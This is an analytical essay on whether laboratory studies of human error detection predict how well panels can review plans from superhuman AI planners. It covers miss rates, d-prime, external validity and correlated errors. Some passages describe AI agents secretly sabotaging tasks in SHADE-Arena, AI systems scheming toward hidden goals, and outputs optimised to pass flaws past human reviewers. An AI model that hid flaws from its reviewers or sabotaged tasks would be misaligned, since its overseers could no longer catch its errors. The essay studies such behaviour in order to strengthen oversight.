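# Whether laboratory studies of human error detection predict oversight of superhuman planners

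## What plan review is, and what it means for a study to predict it

Plan review is the step at which people, with or without AI help, approve, reject or send back a proposed plan before anyone carries it out. Companies and public bodies have long reviewed plans written by people. AI systems now write plans too, and many ideas for keeping advanced AI under control assume that human reviewers will catch bad plans.

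When researchers plant flaws in an AI system's work and ask people to check it without telling them where the flaws are, people often approve the work. Most of these experiments use short tasks and reviewers of modest expertise. People reviewing a superhuman planner, meaning an AI system whose plans beat those of the best human experts in the domain, would instead be judging plans they could not have produced. There are three main views of how the existing failure rates apply to that case: they understate the danger, they overstate it, or they predict little until someone runs an experiment that matches it.

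### One plan and its reviewers

Suppose an AI system proposes a programme to develop a drug for chronic kidney disease. The plan specifies a compound, the animal studies, the doses for the first human trial, what the later trials will measure, a budget and a schedule. A panel of pharmacologists, statisticians and physicians has three weeks to decide whether to approve it. The plan's one serious flaw is that it measures success by a blood marker, which this drug lowers without slowing the disease. The choice looks reasonable because the marker has worked well for other drugs. If the panel approves the plan, the flaw will surface years later, after many patients have taken the drug.

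The panel can also fail by rejecting good steps. A superhuman planner would sometimes propose steps that look mistaken to experts but are right, and a panel that rejected every such step would lose much of the benefit of having the planner.

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* uses drug development as an example of work that no one should hand to a single opaque system. Much thinking about AI risk starts from what Drexler calls a unitary agent, one system that holds goals, forms plans internally and acts on them. The open agency model splits those jobs. People give a goal to several generative models, which propose various plans. Separate critics help to compare the plans and select one. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a budget and a deadline, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler notes that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of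 these roles, so the planner could be superhuman.

The arrangement depends heavily on evaluation, because a bad plan does harm only if someone selects it. Drexler expects plans to be readable, since the systems that execute them have to interpret them, and he suggests rejecting plans with poor explanations. That filter would not stop the kidney programme, because it is explained clearly even though it is wrong.

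Drexler's essay allows AI models as well as people to evaluate plans. One reader worried that human reviewers would make an open agency too slow. Another replied that AI models could do the evaluating, and would have to for a job like surgery with nanoscale machines, because no human could check terabytes of instructions. As long as people make the final decision, human error detection matters whether they read the plan themselves or only decide whether to believe the AI critics that read it.

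Developers already build systems with such a step. *Osprey* (2025) describes software for running AI agents on the control systems of a particle accelerator. The software produces a complete plan before it acts on the machine, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) sets out a design in which the planner also writes the success criteria in advance, and nothing runs until a person has approved both the plan and the criteria. AI critics later judge the results by those criteria. Under this design, the person who approves the kidney programme would also approve the blood marker as the test of whether it worked, and the critics would repeat the mistake.

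### The parts of a detection experiment

An experiment on error detection is a small, controlled version of this step. It needs reviewers, material for them to review, flaws in some of that material, a time limit or norm, an incentive, and a scoring rule. The experimenters choose each of these, and each choice can change the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these choices in practice.

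The reviewers were 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each used an AI coding agent on six tasks, each requiring a single function. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. On the last two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

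These defects were planted flaws, which experimenters insert so that they know the right verdict in advance. Nobody can score a reviewer without that verdict, called the ground truth. But planted flaws reflect the experimenter's idea of a flaw rather than the errors the system would have made. They differ from natural errors, which a system makes because it is mistaken, and from optimised errors, which survive because training or selection rewarded output that reviewers approve. Results also depend heavily on which flaws are planted, since participants corrected 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another.

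Participants decided when a task was done. They spent an average of about 11 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and about 6 on those they did not. The researchers paid them for their time, which gave them no financial reason to find more bugs.

A study's miss rate depends on how it scores detection. Dissanayake and colleagues counted each silent defect as resolved or unresolved, and 43 of 71 were unresolved, which gives the 61% miss rate used as an example below. In four of those 43 cases, however, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Counting those four as detections lowers the miss rate to 55%. The lower figure is arguably the better guide for plan review, since a panel that spots a flaw can send the plan back without knowing how to fix it.

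### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

The detection rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers identify as flawed, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they reject. A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, combines the two rates. It treats each item as producing some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between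 them. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, the formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With 80% detection and 20% false alarms, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68 and c is zero. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

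| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 95% | 48.5% | 1.68 | −0.80 |
| Lenient | 39% | 2.5% | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| Guessing | 39% | 39% | 0 | 0.28 |

The balanced, suspicious and lenient reviewers are equally good at telling flawed work from sound work. They differ only in how much doubt they need before they reject. The lenient reviewer misses 61% of flaws despite having considerable skill, which is the same miss rate as the guesser, who has none. Dissanayake and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the correct tasks in their main text, so the 61% miss rate they report could in principle come from either kind of reviewer, or from anyone in between.

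The distinction matters in practice, although the clearest recent cases have AI models as the reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how the recommending system had checked its work. Detection stayed close to 100% throughout, but one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed, which the detection rate alone would not have shown. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test in which AI reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes.

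*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues for analysing human overseers in the same terms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from the design of employment tests, arguing that a test has to score sound items too because scoring only hits rewards suspicion. People can also shift their criterion when misses or false alarms have worse consequences. A change in incentives can therefore change the detection rate without changing people's ability to recognise a flaw.

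### Carrying a result to another setting

External validity is how far a result holds for people, materials, measures and settings other than those studied. Egami and Hartman (2023) distinguish these four dimensions in *Elements of External Validity*, calling them populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They argue that researchers can assess external validity only against a stated target, since no experiment is valid for everything.

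The programming study differs in several ways from the kidney panel whose performance it would be used to predict. The panel's members are specialists, unlike the study's participants. The material they review differs in length, subject and the source of its flaws. The study scored a repaired function within the session, while the quality of the panel's verdict may stay unknown for years. The panel also works with colleagues, under deadlines and legal liability, whereas the study took place in a paid laboratory session.

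Some of these differences are easier to account for than others. Egami and Hartman separate features that vary within an experiment from features that do not. Programming experience varied among the 36 participants, so an analyst can at least ask how the result would change with more experienced reviewers. The capability gap, meaning how much better the reviewed system is at the task than the reviewer, never came near the superhuman range, because every task was a single function that a competent programmer can write unaided. Reanalyzing the data therefore cannot show what happens when the gap is that large.

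Pooling many studies helps less than one might hope, and *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows why. Suppose novices reviewing short code miss 60% of flaws in one study, and experts reviewing long plans miss 50% in another. These results fit exactly if expertise lowers the miss rate by 10 points and length has no effect, but also if expertise lowers it by 40 points and length raises it by 30. For novices reviewing long plans, the first explanation predicts a miss rate of 60% and the second predicts 90%. Adding participants to the two studies would make their measured miss rates more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

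In general, a set of studies yields at most one fewer independent comparison than there are studies. Boyarsky and colleagues work with microcredit experiments, where six countries supply at most five comparisons for nine features of the lending environment. An analyst can add assumptions and accept a range. If neither expertise nor length can change the miss rate by more than 20 percentage points, the prediction for novices on long plans lies between 40% and 70%. The width of that range shows how much the two studies leave open, provided that the assumption and the simple additive model behind it are right.

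A study can be used to predict the direction of an effect, such as that reviewers miss more flaws as the capability gap widens, or, more ambitiously, its size, such as that reviewers of a superhuman planner will miss 61% of flawed plans. Egami and Hartman show that predicting direction needs much weaker assumptions, though decisions that weigh costs against benefits usually need the size. Predicting direction is still not straightforward, because small differences in design between a study and its replication can introduce a discrepancy that researchers typically overlook, as Slough and Tyson (2025) show in *Sign congruence, external validity and replication*.

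In one respect, a miss rate is harder to generalize to new settings than an effect measured by comparing two groups of reviewers. The comparison cancels out whatever affects both groups equally, such as an unusually difficult set of flaws, but a single group's miss rate still reflects every peculiarity of the study.

### What "understate" and "overstate" mean

A laboratory miss rate understates the problem if, at the same false alarm rate, reviewers in the target setting would miss a larger share of flawed plans than the laboratory reviewers did, and overstates it if they would miss a smaller share. The comparison must hold the false alarm rate fixed because a panel that rejected nine plans in ten would have a low miss rate but be of little use.

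These definitions concern the miss rate, which is only part of the danger. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assess the effectiveness of human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and the severity of harm. For plan review, the expected harm from flawed plans is roughly a product:

harm per 100 plans = flawed plans per 100 × miss rate × average harm of a flawed plan once carried out.

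If 2 plans in 100 are flawed and reviewers miss 61% of them, about 1.2 flawed plans per 100 go ahead. The laboratory supplies the 61%. It cannot supply the 2, because the experimenters decided how many items to spoil, and it does not measure the harm. (The terms are also not fully independent, since people may search differently when flaws are rare.)

The miss rate and the danger can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose a better planner produces only 1 flawed plan in 200, but its flaws are so subtle that reviewers miss 95% of them. The laboratory miss rate of 61% is then far too low, yet fewer than 0.5 flawed plans per 100 go ahead. If the better planner is also given tasks on which a failure does ten times the harm, total harm is almost four times what it was. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, draw a related distinction for AI systems that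 do AI research: the amount of oversight needed depends on how often errors occur, the volume of work and the stakes of each decision, and it can change while the reviewers' ability stays the same. They add that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI in that work.

The product also rests on the unstated assumption that reviewers miss serious flaws as often as mild ones. Suppose one of the 2 flawed plans would do 1 unit of harm and the other 10. If reviewers miss each flaw 61% of the time, the expected harm is 6.7 units. If they miss the mild flaw 22% of the time and the serious one every time, the average miss rate is still 61%, but the expected harm is 10.2 units.

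## What experiments on human reviewers have measured

The 61% miss rate in the examples above averages over very different people and tasks. Among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied, self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This trend is unsurprising, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact figures are unreliable. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones.

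### How programmers miss defects in AI-written code

In 65 of the 71 attempts at a task with a silent defect, participants went beyond the mandatory automatic check, but they often checked the wrong thing. Of the 43 unresolved defects, 29 remained because the participant ran only the mandatory check or added something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases the participant tested for a different problem, and in five more the test exposed the defect but the participant misread the output. Participants noticed the remaining four defects but failed to fix them. In the billing task, entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect immediately, because the balance should have been zero.

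Participants usually did not know when they had failed. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases. In the first half of the session, their confidence averaged 4.30 for defects they had resolved and 4.12 for those they had not. A supervisor who asked these reviewers how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about which approvals to distrust.

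A recent failure may have made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. If the pattern is real, vigilance fades after a single success, which would make it harder to oversee a planner that is usually right. The difference survived a correction for task difficulty, but the 1-of-11 result comes from six people, and participants did about as well before a visible failure as after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

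Halfway through the session, participants also saw the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Either feedback or practice could explain the rise.

All these defects were planted. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) instead used mistakes that language models had made themselves. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's output, for 26 short functions. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect assertion for each function and left out trivial or very long ones, so the assertions were not a natural sample of the models' output. Each of the 86 Python programmers judged ten assertions in 45 to 60 minutes.

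The programmers recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions and accepted 74% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. A detection rate of 49% with a false alarm rate of 26% gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33. These programmers could tell good work from bad to some extent, but far less well than the hypothetical lenient reviewer with a d′ of 1.68. (The figure is rough, since it pools people and items of varying difficulty.)

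Most of the assertions came with a plain-language explanation of what they did, but the explanations gave no overall benefit. Participants were less accurate when an explanation was inaccurate or incomplete than when it was good. They were also more confident with these flawed explanations than with none, averaging 4.25 rather than 3.99. That is a poor sign for plan review, where reviewers usually depend on the planner's own account of why the plan will work.

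### Checking answers from a model that knows more

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Most participants could not answer these questions unaided, whereas a programmer can, with effort, work out whether a short function is correct. In both experiments, a language model had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

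In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They made an initial guess, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem and then gave a final answer, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. Questioning the model raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done slightly better by accepting its original answer every time.

Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, but in an exploratory analysis they were right more often on the questions where the model had been wrong. Telling people about a possible bonus made no detectable difference.

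An accuracy of 71% is a poor measure of error detection, because a person who accepted every answer would score 75% and catch no errors. Recchia and colleagues report counts that allow a better estimate. Each participant saw exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, so there were 192 errors in total. Participants got 72 of those questions right, a detection rate of 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, close to the figure for the programmers judging assertions. Tossing a coin would have caught half of the errors but also rejected half of the correct answers.

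Even the 38% somewhat overstates the reviewers' skill. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, though it had earlier got the question wrong. In 40, reviewers drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking the question in different ways. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was consistently wrong or deceived competently.

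The first experiment was a weak test because reviewers had only seven minutes and no outside sources, so the second gave them better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had completed a short trial conscientiously. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They earned $17.50 per question, and the last 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer. Half received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

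Accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, again almost exactly what participants would have scored by accepting every answer unchecked. Online research made participants more confident in the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but more so when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a reviewer who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion. Reviewers of the kidney programme could make the same mistake if they verified its dosing, budget and animal studies and took these as support for the blood marker.

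Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so we cannot conclude from their scores that seeing the answers did harm, but their average suggests that the model's advantage largely disappeared once people could use a search engine. The experiment therefore tests reviewers who know less than the model but can look up much of what they don't know.

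Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tried. They say one can infer little from the results about the broader prospects of scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems.

### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked separately at cases that an overall accuracy figure combines. They assembled 1,886 questions, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science, fact-finding and judgments about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. About 420 people without specialist training answered them, taking around three minutes per question. On the test questions the researchers analysed, a majority vote of the human raters was correct 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini.

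The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident, where human help should be most useful. A new group of 46 people saw the model's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own. On 122 test questions, the results depended heavily on whether the model's own answer was right:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
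|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% correct | 19.3% correct |
| People shown the two answers | 60.9% correct | 24.6% correct |

The improvement is statistically significant in the first column but not in the second. On questions the model got wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. The suggestions did not cause all of these failures, since people without them did even worse on the same questions, most of which were hard for everyone.

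That overlap limits what a human check can add. Across the full test set, the model was wrong and the human majority right on 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could therefore have gained at most 8.9 percentage points over the model alone. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried, which used the stated confidence of both sides, gained 0.4 points, and their study was too small to distinguish that from zero.

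### What the pooled studies add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found similar results in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

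They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the pooled experiments, which used the same design on different tasks, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but not on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This would explain the results,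 but comparing experiments cannot establish it, because the tasks on which people beat AI differ in other ways from those on which they lose.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data, and found the same pattern. In the October 2026 run, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.35. The second average comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI on its own. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average would be a safe prediction for any particular task.

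These numbers measure overall performance, not error detection. A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone either by approving its mistakes or by overruling its correct answers. The pooled figures do not distinguish between these two failures, which have very different consequences for a panel reviewing plans.

### Experiments with plans and agents

Very few researchers have asked people to review anything called a plan. The closest study is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Its 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI assistant that produced a plan, listing the steps it would follow, and a draft. Some participants had to answer questions about the plan before judging the draft. Asking them to identify the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance on the assistant the most, without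 adding to their mental load. Participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed.

The result is encouraging for the kidney panel, whose plan fails on this kind of assumption. But the participants judged a finished draft they could read, while the panel has only the plan.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three studies in which people checked the recorded steps of an AI agent that operates a computer for a user. With the standard display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

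*Waypoint* (2026) also cites some evidence from ordinary work, the deployment of a programming tool called HULA, in which engineers had to approve a plan before the AI wrote any code. They approved 82% of the plans that the tool successfully generated. That rate alone doesn't show whether they were careless, since it would be ideal if 82% of the plans were sound but alarming if only half were. *Waypoint* also describes interviews with experienced developers, who sometimes assumed that the agent had followed the plan and therefore reviewed the code less closely.

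### What the experiments share and what they leave out

The table compares the four experiments that tell most about individual reviewers and whose terms of payment are known.

| Experiment | Participants | Minutes per item | Source of flaws | Incentives | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, mostly intermediate | About 6 for missed defects, 11 for resolved ones | Planted by researchers | Paid for time | Resolved 39% of silent defects |
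| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people recruited online | About 7 | Natural errors by GPT-3.5 | Flat payment; half knew of a possible £6 bonus | 71% accuracy; the model alone scored 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 selected freelancers | About 20 | Natural errors by GPT-4 | $17.50 per question; some also earned $15 per correct answer | 73–74% accuracy; more confidence in wrong answers after research |
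| Xu and colleagues | About 420 people without help, 46 shown two answers | About 3 | Mostly natural errors by GPT-5-mini | £15 per hour | With the model wrong, 19% correct without help and 25% with it |

The longest of these reviews took about 20 minutes. Participants worked alone, and few were specialists in what they were judging. The same is true of much of the wider literature. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should and reject it when they should not. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. In almost half, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

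Flaws were also far more common in these studies than anyone would tolerate in a working planner. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, and Kaufman and colleagues showed people assertions of which half were incorrect. If only 2 in 100 plans were flawed, a reviewer would have much less reason to expect a problem in any one of them.

No participant in these experiments reviewed a long plan with parts that depend on one another and effects that take years to appear. In the questions and short functions they reviewed, the evidence of a flaw could usually be found within a page of it or through a web search. No experiment used a professional team, in which a statistician might notice what a physician had overlooked. The engineers who used HULA were professionals doing real work, but their approval rate doesn't measure how many flaws they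 missed.

Almost none of these experiments used material from a hostile author. The one partial exception is a study by Xu and colleagues, which took some of its material from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an AI agent is told to complete an ordinary job while secretly doing something harmful. Participants read records of the agent's behaviour and decided whether it was suspicious. They were right 44% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 58% of the time. About two thirds of the records contained successful sabotage, so calling every record suspicious would have scored about 67%.

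The human reviewers' apparently poor result is hard to interpret because the researchers counted a record as innocent if the agent had failed to complete its harmful task. A participant who spotted an unsuccessful attempt at sabotage could therefore have been marked wrong. The agents had also been told to misbehave but had not been trained on which kinds of sabotage human reviewers tend to miss, so even these flaws are not optimised errors in the sense used here.

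None of the participants in the table's four experiments faced real consequences, such as having to answer to a patient, an employer or a court for what they approved. The largest penalty for a single wrong answer was $15, which applied to the freelancers in the later wave.

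## The view that laboratory failure rates understate the danger

Reviewers in the laboratory experiments missed at least half of the flaws, even though they could usually find the evidence of a flaw on the page or with a web search, and nobody had trained a system to get flaws past them. People who think the laboratory rates understate the danger argue that reviewers of a superhuman planner would have neither advantage.

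### The argument from automated research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives the fullest version of the argument. It examines a proposal to hand alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, to AI agents. Each generation of agents would study the next and help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Like the kidney panel, the people who review that assessment have to approve a long chain of reasoning before they can see whether its conclusion holds.

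The argument applies even if the agents are honest. It begins with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is choosing what to measure. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much that reveals. The blood marker in the kidney programme is a similar stand-in. Another such task is combining many results whose errors may be related. An agent that learns these tasks from human judgements will also learn the flaws in those judgements, and later reviewers will tend to overlook the same errors.

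Human researchers also make errors that their colleagues overlook. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. Bowkis and colleagues therefore need the further claim that errors in AI research will be harder to catch than errors in human research. They give five reasons: optimisation for approval, mistakes unlike human ones, correlated outputs, sheer volume, and arguments that no human can follow.

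### Errors that reviewers are unlikely to notice

Developers train AI systems on human approval more directly than anyone trains a scientist. This training tends to remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, that human raters err in predictable ways. A system that predicted their ratings perfectly would therefore also predict their mistakes, and could score well by producing work that triggers those mistakes.

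Review can have a similar effect without any training. If the kidney panel sends back every plan in which it finds a fault, and the planner keeps revising, the panel will eventually approve either a sound plan or one whose faults it cannot see. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes developers who keep asking an AI for ideas until they can no longer spot a flaw, and points out that this does not remove the actual flaws. Training experiments have begun to measure how much harder the surviving flaws are to catch as the selection gets stronger.

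Reviewers may miss some errors because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. A reviewer might not think to check for this mistake, although it is trivial to fix.

AI errors may be less alien than this suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three older language models with those of human forecasters. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models and the humans tended to err in the same direction in the same subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence, because the figure rests on only five subject areas and the correlation for later questions was −0.28. Even if the similarity held up, it would not be very reassuring, because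 reviewers who share a planner's bias would have difficulty noticing it.

### Many outputs with the same mistake

The claim about correlated outputs has the most data behind it, though the data come from AI models judging short items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about as much as this number of independent votes:

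effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

On the main set of questions, φ was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. But many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority.

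Spiro found an even higher average correlation of 0.77 between the models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from the method, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome makes errors correlate even when the forecasts are otherwise unrelated.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. If the trend continues, capable AI critics will increasingly share the blind spots of the planner they are supposed to check.

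Correlation is only part of what determines how often two checkers fail together, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the parts. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Two critics that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, and 8.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. If each accepted only 10%, both would accept 3.7% at the same correlation. More accurate critics can therefore help even if their errors remain just as correlated. Choosing critics from different developers seems to help less. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but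 the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly.

Shared errors can also mislead people who review each piece of work correctly. Suppose the kidney plan cites ten analyses, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, all ten would almost never mislead at once. But if all ten assume that the blood marker tracks the disease, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that all ten are misleading. A panel that treated the analyses as independent would be far too confident. Laboratory experiments on human reviewers mostly scored separate items, so their miss rates do not include this kind of failure.

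Volume makes the problem worse because an AI system can produce far more supporting research than a human team. Reviewers then have less time for each study and more possible connections between studies to consider. The panel could ask an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice, as Bowkis and colleagues observe. Volume still seems the easiest of the five problems to reduce, since an organisation can hire more reviewers or limit what it accepts.

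### Plans that depend on facts the reviewers do not know

The hardest case is a plan that reviewers would not understand even with unlimited time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI systems might solve alignment problems with concepts people lack, or with rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could examine.

Yudkowsky argues that any sufficiently superior plan will have this problem. If people could not have made the plan themselves, the planner must know something they do not, at least that these actions lead to the desired result. People then cannot work out everything the plan will do from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky compares them to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have not discovered.

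This shows that reviewers lack a relevant fact before they see the plan, but not that they could not learn it. A chemist who could never have thought of a particular synthesis may follow it easily once it is written down, or may test the doubtful step in an afternoon. The air conditioner is a harder case because the missing knowledge is a whole body of physics. Even there, a small working model would show that the air comes out cold, although not whether the refrigerant is poisonous. Yudkowsky's conclusion is also mainly about what *AGI Ruin* calls pivotal acts, actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, so it does not follow that experts could not check a better drug trial.

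Many people find the view implausible because checking work usually seems easier than doing it. For example, checking a solution to an equation is easier than finding one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that such examples are misleading because they come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy their solutions are to check. It is therefore unsurprising that checking these solutions tends to be easier than finding them.

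Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually halts. This is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Checking is harder than writing here because the checker has to be right about any program someone might submit, while the writer needs only one that works.

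Paul Christiano replies that a reviewer can reject any program that does not obviously halt. Reviewers lose little by doing this when simple programs work just as well. They would lose more with a superhuman planner if experts could not easily follow its most valuable plans, because rejecting all of those plans would produce a high false alarm rate. How much the halting example matters for plan review therefore depends on how many of the planner's best plans have a version that people can check.

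### What the view predicts for experiments

If this view is right, reviewers' sensitivity to errors (d′) should fall as the systems they check become more capable, even when the reviewers and their time, tools and pay stay the same. A rising miss rate would not be enough to show this, because reviewers may become more lenient as they learn that a system is usually right. d′ should also fall when the same reviewers check equally capable systems whose training rewarded human approval more strongly.

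None of the experiments on human reviewers described so far tests either prediction cleanly. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in one experiment and GPT-4 in the other, but they also changed the reviewers, the time and the pay. A better test needs work that is beyond the reviewers' ability but already known to be right or wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues propose some such tasks. The view would lose much of its support if d′ stayed level as the capability gap widened, or if reviewers caught errors from systems trained heavily on approval as often as those from comparable systems without that training.

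### Where the argument is weakest

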